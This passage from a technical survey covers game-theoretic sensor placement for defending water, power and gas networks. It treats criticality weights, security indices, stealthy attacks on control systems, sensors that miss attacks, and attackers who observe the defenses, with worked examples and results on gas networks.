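Only the ratios between the weights affect the placement. If a contaminant turns out to be twice as toxic everywhere as expected, all the losses double, including the game value, but the best placement stays the same. So the utility can badly misjudge the total harm and still place its sensors well, as long as it is wrong by the same factor everywhere.

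Harm also depends on the time of the attack, so weights averaged over the day can mislead the operator. Suppose an injection at junction A would affect 4,000 people at 8 a.m., 500 at night and 2,250 on average, while one at junction B would affect 2,000 at any time. The operator has one sensor, which can monitor either junction. With the average as A's weight, the operator would monitor A 53% of the time, and the expected harm from an attack there at 8 a.m. would be about 1,880 people. Using A's worst hour instead would put the sensor there two thirds of the time and limit the expected harm from an attack on either junction to 1,333 people.

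Taking the worst hour is correct if the same sensors detect an injection at any hour. If the water changes direction during the day, the operator should treat an injection at each hour as a separate component, with its own weight and its own set of locations where a sensor would detect it.

Simulated weights are more reproducible than expert scores but can leave out many consequences. The National Research Council found that the department tended to estimate the consequences that were easiest to quantify and paid little attention to secondary economic effects or changes in people's behavior. For example, a count of people exposed to contaminated water omits the harm done when a city loses trust in its water supply.

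### The security index

Control engineers have developed a third kind of weight, which measures how easily an attacker could avoid detection. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (2018) assigns a security index to each actuator (a device, such as a valve or pump, that acts on the system). The index is the smallest number of sensors and actuators, including the actuator itself, that an attacker must control to attack that actuator without changing any sensor reading the operator receives.

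Suppose a tank has an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor. An attacker who opens the inlet valve raises the water level. To hide this, the attacker can either falsify the sensor's readings or open the outlet valve by a matching amount. Either way the attacker needs two devices, so the inlet valve's index is 2. A second level sensor on the same tank would not raise the index, because the attacker could still use the outlet valve. But if the operator adds a flow meter at the inlet that the attacker cannot falsify, no hidden attack on the inlet valve is possible, and its index becomes infinite.

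Milošević and colleagues converted the index into weights for the power system as follows.

| Security index | Criticality weight |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 to 15 | 0.6 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.4 |
| More than 20 | 0.2 |
| No hidden attack possible | 0 |

The boundaries are a matter of judgment, and one additional device can lower a weight by 0.2. The index also measures how easy an attack is to hide rather than how much harm it would do. A load that serves a hospital gets the same weight as one that serves a warehouse if attacks on the two are equally hard to hide. Some devices are also harder to take over than others, though the calculation can allow for this, according to the 2018 paper.

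The original index requires an accurate model of the system. *Actuator Security Index for Structured Systems* (2020) uses only the system's structure, meaning which parts influence which others. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) instead uses recorded inputs and outputs.

### The damage a hidden attack can do

The security index covers only attacks that leave no trace. A real attacker can accept a small trace, as long as it does not set off an alarm. Several games use the system's dynamics to measure how visible or damaging such an attack can be.

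Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem*, set up a zero-sum game in which an attacker picks nodes and a defender picks the same number of sensor locations. The payoff is the attack's visibility, the largest factor by which the system can amplify the attack signal on its way to the sensors. They studied tree-shaped networks and applied the game to a platoon of vehicles that adjust their speeds to each other. When the defender placed the sensors optimally, networks in which influence ran both ways along each link were more secure than those in which it ran only one way.

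A later version of the game subtracts the attack's greatest visibility from its greatest effect on a target. In *A Single-Adversary-Single-Detector Zero-Sum Game in Networked Control Systems*, Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2022) object that different attack signals might produce the two maximums. They also point out that the attacker wants low visibility, so the calculation should not assume the most visible signal.

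Their alternative is the output-to-output gain. The energy of a signal is the square of its deviation from normal, added up over time. For an attack at node *a* and a sensor at node *m*,

*J*(*a*, *m*) = the largest energy at the target, given that the energy at the sensor is at most 1,

where 1 is the threshold for an alarm. The same attack signal has to satisfy the limit at the sensor and do the damage at the target.

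For a small system, suppose pipes connect three tanks in a row, and let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the deviations of their water levels from normal. Each level tends to return to normal and also moves toward the levels of the neighboring tanks. The third tank follows the equation

d*x*₃/d*t* = (*x*₂ − *x*₃) − *x*₃ = *x*₂ − 2*x*₃.

The target is tank 3. The attacker can tamper with the inflow to tank 1 or tank 2, and the operator has one sensor to place at either of those two tanks.

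If the attacker makes the level in tank 2 oscillate at frequency ω, the level in tank 3 oscillates with 1/√(ω² + 4) times the amplitude. The energy at tank 3 is 1/(ω² + 4) times the energy at tank 2. This ratio is at most 1/4, so a sensor at tank 2 limits the damage to 1/4 wherever the attack begins. The same method gives the results for a sensor at tank 1.

| | Attack through tank 1 | Attack through tank 2 |
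|---|---|---|
| Sensor at tank 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Sensor at tank 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An attack through tank 2 disturbs tanks 1 and 3 equally, so a sensor at tank 1 allows damage of up to 1. The operator should always monitor tank 2, since randomizing would allow more damage.

If the target is tank 2, the sensor is at tank 3 and the attack is through tank 1, the ratio is reversed, and the energy at the target is ω² + 4 times the energy at the sensor. At a frequency of 10, that factor is 104. Tank 3 smooths out rapid changes, so a fast enough oscillation can do any amount of damage without raising an alarm. The payoff that Nguyen and colleagues criticize would not reflect this danger. Both maximums in that payoff come from slow attacks, because the system amplifies slow signals most, and the payoff is a small finite number.

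Nguyen and colleagues proved that damage in such networks is limited exactly when the sensor is no more links away from the point of attack than the target is. The proof assumes that the system has no unstable zeros, a technical condition on its dynamics. In an example with ten nodes, only two sensor locations met the distance condition for every possible attack. The better one, which the operator should use almost all the time, limited the damage to 1.47, and the other limited it to 1.77. Every other location allowed unlimited damage from some attack, and even a small chance of unlimited damage makes the average damage unlimited.

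A year later, *Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Attacks* (Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev, 2023) allowed several sensors and a target unknown to the operator, who assigns a probability to each possible target. The attacker sees the sensors before choosing where to strike. The damage is bounded for every combination of attack and target only if every node has a sensor on it or on a neighboring node, so the sensors must form a set cover of the network.

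This is a serious restriction, since the criticality game is meant for operators who have too few sensors for a set cover. The restriction comes from allowing attacks of any strength, although a real pump has a maximum speed. *Scalable and Optimal Security Allocation in Networks against Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2024) limits the energy of the attack signal as well as the energy at the sensors. In the three-tank system, an attack through tank 1 with energy *E* can then cause damage of at most *E*/16 at tank 2, even with no sensors. The 2024 method also finds the best sensor locations without computing the damage for every pair of choices, so it can handle larger networks.

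Other work has made these games more realistic. *A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement* (2022) lets the players be uncertain about the system and uses the value-at-risk, a level of damage that an attack is unlikely to exceed. *Optimal Detector Placement in Networked Control Systems under Cyber-attacks* (2023) applies the game to a standard 14-bus power system. *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (August 2026) looks for the best sensor locations from the network's structure, both for a known set of attack points and for all the sets an attacker might choose. Katz centrality scores a node by counting the routes that connect it to others, giving longer routes less weight.

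An operator could set criticality weights equal to the damage that a limited attack causes when there are no sensors. The resulting game value would be too optimistic, however, because the criticality game assumes that a monitored attack causes no loss, whereas in these games an attacker can always do some damage by staying just below the alarm threshold.

### The cost of wrong weights

The weights will contain errors whichever source the operator uses. Suppose every estimated weight is within *d* of the true one. How much worse can the best placement for the estimates be than the best placement for the true weights?

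Under any placement, a component is unmonitored with some probability *q*(*e*), and an attack on it costs *w*(*e*) *q*(*e*) on average. Since *q*(*e*) is at most 1, an error of *d* in the weight changes this cost by at most *d*. The worst-case loss of any placement therefore also changes by at most *d*. This gives three steps:

1. The true loss of the chosen placement is at most *d* more than its estimated loss.
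2. Its estimated loss is no more than the estimated loss of the truly best placement, because the operator chose the best placement for the estimates.
3. The estimated loss of the truly best placement is at most *d* more than its true loss.

The chosen placement therefore loses at most 2*d* more than the best one. The argument holds for any number of sensors and for overlapping monitoring sets. It does not cover mistakes about which components a sensor can monitor.

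In the four-location example, the estimated weights are 1 for the pump, 0.5 for the tank, 0.25 for the pipe and 0.1 for the hydrant. An operator with one sensor who uses these weights never monitors the pipe and expects to lose at most 1/3. If the pipe's weight is really 0.6, the attacker can strike it without risk and cause a loss of 0.6. With the correct weight, the formula for separate monitoring sets gives placement probabilities of 4/7 for the pump, 2/7 for the pipe and 1/7 for the tank, which limit the expected loss to 3/7, or about 0.43. The error therefore raises the loss by about 0.17, well below the bound of 2 × 0.35 = 0.70.

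In other networks the extra loss comes close to the bound of 2*d*. Suppose an operator with one sensor estimates that 100 components have weight 0.8 and one has weight 0.79. The estimated game value is 0.792, which is above 0.79, so the operator never monitors the last component. If the true weights are 0.7 for the hundred and 0.89 for the last one, every estimate is within *d* = 0.1 of the true weight, but the operator loses 0.89 when the best placement would lose only 0.69.

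If the pipe's true weight were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the operator would lose nothing, because the placement already ignores the pipe. Underestimating the weight matters only if the true weight exceeds the game value of 1/3. An operator with limited time to check the estimates should therefore start with unmonitored components whose estimated weights are just below the game value.

If each weight has a known upper limit, the operator can also plan for errors by solving the game with those limits in place of the estimates. A higher weight never reduces the loss from an attack, so this placement gives the best possible guarantee for any weights within the limits. With an upper limit of 0.6 for the pipe, the operator loses at most 3/7. If the pipe's weight is really 0.25, that is about 0.10 more than the 1/3 the operator could have guaranteed by using the true weight. Wrongly relying on the lower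 estimate would add about 0.17 to the loss.

Upper limits also help in the situation that Brown and Cox describe, where the attacker can find out that a component is unusually vulnerable on a particular day. An average weight is too low for that day, but an upper limit still holds.

Errors in real weights can be large. According to the National Research Council, an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10 is not uncommon even in mature risk assessments. If each weight's upper limit is three times its lower limit, an operator who plans with the upper limits loses at most three times as much as one who knows the true weights. A utility with such rough estimates would probably gain more from more accurate weights than from a better algorithm.

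### Attackers with different or unknown priorities

The weights describe the operator's losses, but an attacker may want something else. A saboteur might prefer a famous fountain to a pumping station. The equilibrium placement of the zero-sum game still protects the operator, because it limits the expected loss from an attack on any one component to at most the game value *V*. If the attacker chooses among targets at random, the expected loss is an average of these losses, so it is also at most *V*, whatever the probabilities.

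This guarantee requires accurate weights, or upper limits on them, and an attacker who strikes one component without seeing that day's sensors. The weights must also measure harm to the operator. If they are based on the security index, the game value limits how easy the targets are to attack on average, not how much damage the attacks do. An attacker who cares about damage might choose a harder target that is far more important.

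As the example of the monument and the power station showed, an operator who knows the attacker's priorities can do better, but only if that knowledge is correct. In the earlier example of a pump of weight 1 and a valve of weight 0.5, suppose the attacker values the valve at *r* times the pump. If the sensor is at the pump with probability *p*, the attacker's expected gain is 1 − *p* from the pump and *rp* from the valve, so the attacker prefers the valve when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). The operator's expected loss from an attack on the valve is 0.5*p*, so the operator can set *p* just above 1/(1 + *r*) to draw the attack to the valve and lose about 0.5/(1 + *r*).

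If *r* = 2, the loss is about 1/6, half the zero-sum value of 1/3, but it rises to 2/3 if the attacker in fact wants the pump.

Often the operator knows only a range for *r*. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich studied this problem in 2013 for security games in which each of the attacker's payoffs lies in a known interval, and looked for the placement with the best worst-case outcome. In the pump and valve game, if the operator knows only that *r* is at least 1, setting *p* just above 1/2 draws the attacker to the valve and limits the loss to about 1/4, which is still better than 1/3.

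The advantage disappears if the range includes 0.5, the ratio of the operator's own weights. An attacker with *r* = 0.5 ranks every option as the zero-sum attacker does and can force a loss of 1/3 against any placement. In any network, if the attacker's values might be proportional to the operator's weights, no placement has a better guarantee than the zero-sum one. An operator should use another placement only with good evidence that the attacker's priorities differ from its own.

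Economists and political scientists had earlier studied attackers whose preferences are unknown, in games where the defender strengthens sites instead of placing sensors. Powell (2007) considered how a government should divide limited defenses among sites, including when it is unsure which ones terrorists prefer. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) assumed that the attacker observes the defenses but the defender does not know the attacker's preferences. In their model, defending one site makes an attack elsewhere more likely, and the defender may do best to leave some sites undefended. They also found that the defender prefers to make the allocation public, because an attacker who can see which sites are strong may attack one that matters less to the defender. Publicity works for defenses that remain effective when the attacker knows about them, but not for the daily locations of a few sensors.

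## Sensors that miss attacks, and attackers with several targets, 2022 to 2026

Even with accurate criticality weights, an operator can lose more than the game predicts if the sensors miss attacks. Infrared cameras, for example, can find gas leaks but work less well on buried pipes, and rain, strong wind or bright sunlight can hamper drone-mounted cameras. Bahamondes and Dahan therefore gave each sensor location *v* a detection probability *p*(*v*), the chance that a sensor there detects an attack on any given component in its monitoring set. They presented a later version of this work, *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2025), at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation.

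In this model, sensors fail independently, so the probability that they all miss an attack is the product of their individual miss probabilities. If two sensors with *p* = 0.5 monitor the same pipe, both miss an attack with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second sensor halves the chance of a miss, whereas it would add nothing if sensors were perfect. Independence is an optimistic assumption for drones, because one storm can ground all of them.

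As with perfect sensors, the loss also depends on which overlapping locations hold sensors at the same time. Suppose two locations can monitor a pipe, both have *p* = 0.5, and each holds a sensor half the time. If the operator alternates between them, the pipe always has one sensor and the miss rate is 0.5. If the operator fills both or neither with equal probability, the miss rate is 0.25 with both sensors and 1 with none, for an average of 0.625.

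The two schedules differ by *p*²/2, which is 0.5 for perfect sensors but only 0.02 when *p* = 0.2. Coordinating overlapping sensors therefore matters most when they are reliable.

### Separate locations

When monitoring sets do not overlap, placement probabilities are still enough. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* solves this case for any number of sensors and attacks. The loss is the number of undetected attacks, so all components count equally.

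With one sensor and one attack, both players usually choose each location with probability proportional to 1/*p*. A location where detection is less reliable needs more sensor time to be as risky for the attacker as the others, as in the earlier example of checkpoints on a road and a river. Extra sensors or attacks can change this pattern. Suppose an infrared camera detects an attack on an exposed pipe with probability 1, on a partly covered pipe with probability 1/2, and on a buried pipe with probability 1/4. Each pipe has its own sensor location. The table gives the equilibrium placement probabilities.

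| | One sensor, one attack | One sensor, two attacks | Two sensors, one attack | Two sensors, two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed pipe | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/4 or more | 1/2 |
| Partly covered pipe | 2/7 | 2/3 | 1/2 or more | 1 |
| Buried pipe | 4/7 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Expected undetected attacks | 6/7 | 5/3 | 3/4 | 11/8 |

A single sensor is at the buried pipe most of the time when there is one attack, but is never placed there when there are two. With two attacks, the attacker always strikes the buried pipe, where a sensor would detect the attack only a quarter of the time. Moving the sensor between the other two pipes detects the second attack a third of the time.

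With two sensors and one attack, the attacker always strikes the buried pipe and succeeds three times in four. The operator keeps one sensor there and needs the second only three quarters of the time, to stop the other pipes from becoming better targets. A third sensor would not reduce the loss.

The same behavior appears in larger examples. An attacker with many attacks strikes every component at the locations where a sensor would detect the fewest attacks, either because those locations have few components or because detection there is poor. The operator leaves most or all of these locations without sensors. Of the other locations, the operator keeps sensors permanently at those where detection is least reliable and moves the remaining sensors among the rest.

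Two results for perfect sensors and equal weights therefore do not hold when a sensor's reliability depends on its location. The number of attacks can affect the best placement even when that number is small, and the operator may have no use for some of the sensors.

### A smaller linear program for several attacks

When monitoring sets overlap and the attacker can hit several components, both players have too many options to list. The Texas gas network in Bahamondes and Dahan's tests has 6,762 pipelines, and an attacker can choose 136 of them in more than 10²⁸⁷ ways.

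The attacker's side is easy to simplify because undetected attacks add up. Let *q*(*e*) be the probability that an attack on component *e* goes undetected under the operator's randomized placement. An attacker with *a* attacks does best by striking the *a* components with the highest *q*(*e*), so the worst-case loss is the sum of those *a* numbers. The operator can therefore

minimize *a*γ + Σ λ(*e*) subject to γ + λ(*e*) ≥ *q*(*e*) for every component *e*,

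where γ and the λ(*e*) are non-negative. The number γ acts as a cutoff, and λ(*e*) is the amount by which *q*(*e*) exceeds it. For example, if the miss probabilities are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and the attacker has two attacks, a cutoff of 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is the sum of the two largest.

However many attacks there are, the program has one constraint per component and one that makes the placement probabilities add up to 1. Its dual solution gives the probability that the attacker strikes each component. The attacker can achieve any set of these probabilities in which none exceeds 1 and the total is at most *a*.

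The operator's side is harder to simplify because it still has one variable for every placement. Bahamondes and Dahan therefore used column generation, which adds useful placements one at a time. Each round requires finding the operator's best response to the current attack probabilities. They proved that this is NP-hard even if there is one attack, all sensors are equally reliable and at most two locations can monitor each component.

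An integer program can find the best response exactly by going through the locations in a fixed order. For each component, it records the probability that the sensors so far have missed an attack there. If the next location has a sensor that monitors the component, the program multiplies this probability by 1 − *p*; otherwise the probability stays the same. This requires a variable for each pair of component and location, or about two million for Texas.

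### Adding sensors or removing them

Greedy methods are faster. The forward method is the greedy algorithm described earlier, which adds sensors one at a time. The reverse method starts with a sensor at every location and repeatedly removes the one whose removal matters least, until only *b* remain.

The two methods can give different answers. In the seven-component network with locations X, Y and Z, the forward method can end with two sensors that monitor only five components. If all seven components are equally likely targets and the sensors are perfect, the reverse method removes Y first, because that leaves only component 5 unmonitored. The remaining locations, X and Z, are the best pair and monitor six components.

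The reverse method also has the stronger guarantee. If every location has a detection probability of at most *p*, and at most *d* locations can monitor any component, it leaves at most

1/(1 − *p*)^*d*

times as many attacks undetected as the best placement. For *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, this factor is 4. The formula gives no guarantee for perfect sensors, and no efficient method can guarantee any fixed factor for them in general unless P = NP.

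The forward method can do much worse in theory. Even if some placement would detect every attack, it may miss some, and its guarantee only limits the share missed to at most 37%.

An operator can use either greedy method inside column generation. If the greedy answer is always within some factor of the best response, the final randomized placement is within the same factor of the game value, apart from a small error that depends on when the operator stops.

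### Keeping the attack probabilities feasible

The other approach, multiplicative weights, raises the weight of each attack that would have succeeded against the latest placement. The 2011 version needs a weight for every possible attack, which is impossible when an attack can combine 136 pipelines. Bahamondes and Dahan instead update one attack probability per component.

After an update, some probabilities may exceed 1, or their sum may exceed the number of attacks, *a*. A projection step replaces them with the closest feasible probabilities, as measured by relative entropy. The algorithm first caps each value at 1. If the sum still exceeds *a*, it multiplies all the uncapped values by the same factor and caps the results at 1, choosing the factor so that they sum to *a*.

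Suppose the attacker has two attacks and the updated numbers for four components are 1.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Capping the first at 1 gives a total of 2.2, which is still more than 2. Multiplying all four uncapped numbers by 5/6 and then capping the first at 1 gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 2. The time this step takes grows only in proportion to the number of components.

### Tests on ten gas networks

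Bahamondes and Dahan tested these methods on the gas networks of five European countries and five US states. The sensors were drones with infrared cameras, based at compressor stations and processing plants, and each could inspect pipelines within 50 kilometers. The detection probabilities were random numbers between 0.5 and 1. The attacker could strike about 2% of the pipelines, and in most of the networks the operator had just enough drones to monitor 80% of the pipelines at one time.

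The table shows six of the ten networks. The greedy results are for column generation with the forward method. The error is the percentage by which the worst-case number of undetected attacks exceeds the game value.

| Network | Locations | Pipelines | Drones | Attacks undetected at equilibrium | Exact solution | Greedy solution | Greedy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 103 | 116 | 13 | 56% | 1.6 s | 0.3 s | 0% |
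| Louisiana | 196 | 2,680 | 11 | 73% | 209 s | 33 s | 0.8% |
| Texas | 304 | 6,762 | 30 | 78% | 4,826 s | 508 s | 0.4% |
| Italy | 302 | 349 | 21 | 57% | 9,601 s | 2.6 s | 1.4% |
| France | 828 | 964 | 25 | 76% | 15,645 s | 40 s | 1.0% |
| Germany | 638 | 866 | 23 | 71% | 22,569 s | 24 s | 0.9% |

The exact method took more than six hours for Germany, almost five times as long as for Texas, which has far more pipelines but fewer than half as many locations. For the five slowest networks, the approximate methods cut the running time by an average of 94.2%.

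The forward method was more accurate than the reverse method despite its weaker guarantee. Its error stayed below 1.5% with both column generation and multiplicative weights, while the reverse method's error reached 6.6%. The reverse method was also usually slower, since it has to remove 615 of Germany's 638 possible sensors to leave 23. The reverse method's guarantee is not very informative in these tests, because some locations probably had detection probabilities above 0.99, which makes the factor in the guarantee at least 100.

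When sensors are scarce, many attacks go undetected even with a good approximation. In all ten networks, more than half of the attacks go undetected at equilibrium, even though in most of the networks the drones could monitor 80% of the pipelines from a fixed placement. An attacker who knows the strategy concentrates on the least protected pipelines.

On the French network, there was also a trade-off between computing time and the number of placements in the schedule. The exact solution used 91 placements and greedy column generation used 123 to 146, while multiplicative weights used about 6,000. With many drones, however, the exact method was too slow, and multiplicative weights with the forward method was up to ten times faster than the other approximate methods. An operator could shorten the multiplicative-weights schedule afterward by solving the linear program for only those 6,000 placements.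 Some optimal solution would use at most 965 of them, one more than the number of pipelines, and its worst-case loss would be no higher than that of the original schedule.

### Sensors of different accuracy

Detection can also depend on the sensor rather than the location. McCann and Dahan studied an operator who can place sensors of different accuracy at any location. When monitoring sets do not overlap, the operator can cycle the sensors so that several locations get the same average accuracy.

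In the example, sensors at the five locations can monitor 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components respectively. The attacker makes ten attacks, and the operator's four sensors have accuracies of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The operator uses each of these placements a third of the time.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Location 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First placement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None |
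| Second placement | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | None |
| Third placement | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | None |
| Average detection probability | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The attacker strikes all three components at the last two locations and spreads the other seven attacks evenly over the first three locations. On average, the sensors detect 0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.6 attacks and miss 5.4.

With one to four attacks, the operator should instead give all five locations the same average accuracy. The accuracies add up to 2, so each attack has a 2/5 chance of detection. In general, the best placement does not depend on the number of attacks as long as that number is less than the number of locations times the size of the smallest monitoring set. The three gas pipes would satisfy this condition with two attacks, but the result fails there because detection is more reliable on some pipes than on others.

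For overlapping sets, McCann and Dahan cycle the sensors over a smallest set cover. In their test on the Kentucky network, the cover had 19 locations and the ten sensors had accuracies from 0.55 to 1. The accuracies add up to 7.75, so cycling guarantees a detection probability of at least 7.75/19, or about 41%. The full linear program for this case has about 1.54 × 10²⁶ variables.

*Infrastructure Inspection with Imperfect Detection Technology* (2023) combines the two models by letting detection depend on both the detector and the infrastructure. It gives equilibria for the case where the monitoring sets are separate and the attacker has limited resources.

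### Adding criticality weights

All these games count every undetected attack as equally harmful. With criticality weights, an undetected attack on component *e* costs *w*(*e*) instead of 1, so the expected loss is *w*(*e*) *q*(*e*). Each constraint in the linear program for several attacks becomes

γ + λ(*e*) ≥ *w*(*e*) *q*(*e*).

In the best-response problem, the operator multiplies each attack probability by the component's weight. Additional sensors still bring diminishing returns, so both greedy methods still apply and the reverse method's guarantee still holds. Bahamondes and Dahan note that their algorithms apply to the game with unequal criticality that Milošević and colleagues introduced.

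The threshold formula for separate locations and one attack also survives with a small change. To keep the loss at location *i* at or below *V*, the operator needs a placement probability of

ρ(*i*) = max(0, (1 − *V*/*w*(*i*))/*p*(*i*)),

where *w*(*i*) is the weight of the most critical component there. The game value is the smallest *V* for which these probabilities add up to at most *b* and none exceeds 1. It can therefore never be less than *w*(*i*)(1 − *p*(*i*)), the loss when location *i* always has a sensor.

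For the pump of weight 1 and the valve of weight 0.5, one sensor that is equally reliable at both gives these results.

| Detection probability | Sensor at the pump | Sensor at the valve | Game value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

As the sensor gets worse, it should spend more time at the pump. Once its detection probability falls to 0.5, the operator should keep the sensor there permanently, because randomizing gains nothing. A less reliable sensor also raises *V*, so more components fall below the threshold and go unmonitored.

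If sensors can miss attacks, it can also be worthwhile to put two in the same place. Suppose the operator has two sensors with *p* = 0.5 and may put both at the pump. With one at each component, the expected loss is 0.5 from an attack on the pump and 0.25 from one on the valve. With both at the pump, the expected loss is 0.25 from an attack on the pump and 0.5 from one on the valve. Using each arrangement half the time limits the expected loss to 0.375. With two perfect sensors, the operator would put one at each component and reduce the loss to zero.

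With sensors of different accuracy, location *i* needs a total detection probability of at least 1 − *V*/*w*(*i*). For separate locations with one sensor each, a suitable schedule exists if, for every *k*, the *k* largest of these requirements add up to no more than the combined accuracy of the *k* best sensors. When the weights are equal, only the total accuracy matters, but when they are unequal, its division among the sensors can matter too. In the four-location network, where the pump, tank, pipe and hydrant have weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, sensors with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 can limit the expected loss to 0.23. Two sensors with accuracies of 0.7 can only limit it to 0.30, because an attack on the pump always has at least a 30% chance of being missed. A utility's choice between one excellent sensor and two mediocre ones therefore depends partly on how much more critical its most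 critical component is than the others.

### Damage that attackers can move

*Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) studies a smuggler who can move valuable goods to wherever inspections are weakest, whereas a component's criticality weight stays with the component. The inspector has devices of different accuracy, each location can hold a limited number of items, and each side is uncertain about the other's resources.

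In one example without that uncertainty, five locations can hold 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 items. The smuggler has 16 items with a total damage value of 108, and the inspector has four devices with detection rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.55. At equilibrium, the inspector cycles the best three devices over the three largest locations, puts the weakest device at the fourth location and leaves the fifth uninspected. The smuggler puts an item worth 12, the highest value, in the uninspected location and items worth 10 and 12 in the fourth. On average, the inspector detects items worth a total of 73.8.

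The inspector can choose this schedule knowing only which devices are better, not their exact detection rates. So McCann and Dahan found that an inspector gains nothing by keeping the rates secret, but does benefit from knowing more about the smuggler. In a case study of drug inspections at seaports, less uncertainty about shipment volumes let inspectors detect up to $20.04 million more in drugs a year in California and $7.38 million more in Florida.

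In *Strategic resource coordination for detecting illegal activity*, Bahamondes Pizarro (2024) considered locations worth different amounts to the two players, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Each location can hold one item, and the time needed to solve the game grows with the square of the number of locations. The method does not cover overlapping monitoring sets.

Many operators cannot move their sensors every day but can turn them. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps sensors in fixed locations and randomizes the directions they point, while an intruder chooses a path past them. For each set of locations, the game's value measures how well the sensors can protect the area. The benefit of additional sensors diminishes only approximately, a property called weak submodularity, but this still guarantees a level of performance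 for a greedy placement method. In simulations, the method came close to the best detection performance and took much less computing time than the alternatives.

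## Attackers who observe the sensors and adapt, 2015 to 2026

An attacker who watches a network before striking might learn how often each location holds a sensor, or even where the sensors are that day. These two kinds of knowledge affect the expected loss very differently, as the table shows for the game with a pump of weight 1, a valve of weight 0.5 and one sensor.

| What the attacker knows | Sensor at the pump with probability 2/3 | Best the operator can do |
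|---|---|---|
| Only the network, weights and budget | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Also the placement probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Also today's sensor location | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first two rows are the same because the equilibrium placement in a zero-sum game limits the loss to *V* even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as explained in the first section.

If the attacker sees today's location, the defender loses 1 when the sensor is not at the pump and 0.5 when it is not at the valve. The equilibrium placement then gives an average loss of 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, compared with 0.5 if the sensor stays at the pump. Randomizing can never help against such an attacker, because the expected loss from randomizing is an average of the losses from fixed placements, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

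Often the attacker sees the sensor only some of the time. Suppose this happens with probability *s*, and otherwise the attacker knows only the probabilities. With the equilibrium placement, the expected loss is

*s* × 2/3 + (1 − *s*) × 1/3 = (1 + *s*)/3.

This is below 1/2 when *s* is below 1/2, so the operator should keep randomizing unless the attacker sees the sensor more than half the time.

### Intruders who choose a route

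Lin and colleagues compare the three information settings in a network where an intruder travels along links to reach valuable targets. The operator chooses which links to monitor, what type of sensor to use on each, and whether to process its data locally or on a shared server. These choices must stay within a budget, the server's capacity and a limit on the false-alarm probability.

In their example with two routes, two targets and one perfect sensor, the operator gains 1 for each detected attack and loses 1 for each missed one. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack, loses 1 from a detected one, and may attack both targets. An attacker who sees the sensor uses only the other route, so the operator loses 1. If the operator picks the sensor's route by tossing a coin and hides the result, the attacker does best by attacking both targets. The sensor detects one attack and misses the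 other, so the operator breaks even, whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities.

Hiding the sensors also makes the attacker's planning harder. If the attacker can see them, the chance of completing a route undetected is the product of the chances for each link. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the attacker can find the safest route with a shortest-path calculation. This no longer works when the attacker knows only the probability of each sensor placement. Suppose a route has two stages, each with a left and a right door, and the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to put perfect sensors on both left doors or both right doors. Each door is unmonitored half the time, but an intruder who takes both left doors gets through half the time, while one who takes a left door and then a right door is always detected. The attacker therefore has to consider whole routes,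 and Lin and colleagues proved that finding the best one is NP-hard.

Finding the operator's best fixed plan is also NP-hard. Lin and colleagues' method, RADAR, starts with the strongest sensors on every link, downgrades or removes them until the plan is feasible, and then tries upgrades and exchanges. In 3,500 small test cases, its payoff fell short of the optimum by an average of 3.6% of the range of possible payoffs, and by 48% in the worst case. A greedy method that started with no sensors fell short by 43% on average, probably because a single sensor often achieves little when the intruder can go around it.

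For randomized plans, a second method builds a short list of plans and routes, much as column generation does. Its payoffs differed from the exact solutions' payoffs by less than 0.5% of the range on average. However, the networks in these comparisons had at most eight nodes, so the results are weak evidence of performance on a city's water system.

### Cameras that turn

An operator who cannot move the sensors can still hide where they point, as in the game from *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*. Each sensor can face in one of four directions, so ten sensors have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. The payoff is the negative logarithm of the probability that all the sensors miss the intruder. Each sensor contributes to this payoff separately, so the operator can find the best response by choosing each sensor's direction separately,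 comparing only 40 options. The method repeats this step while a multiplicative weights rule shifts the intruder toward less protected paths.

The logarithm simplifies the calculation but changes the operator's objective. Suppose two cameras each detect 90% of intruders in the corridor they face, and the intruder uses one of two corridors. If the cameras always face different corridors, the intruder gets through 10% of the time. If a separate coin toss decides where each camera faces, the intruder gets through about 30% of the time. The expected logarithmic payoff is the same for both schedules, because on average one camera watches each corridor. An operator who uses this method should therefore check the actual probability of a miss afterward.

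The greedy algorithm that chooses the sensor locations solves this game for every candidate at each step. If *v*\* is the best possible game value with *B* sensors, the greedy placement achieves at least

½ (*v*\* − (*B* − 1)ε),

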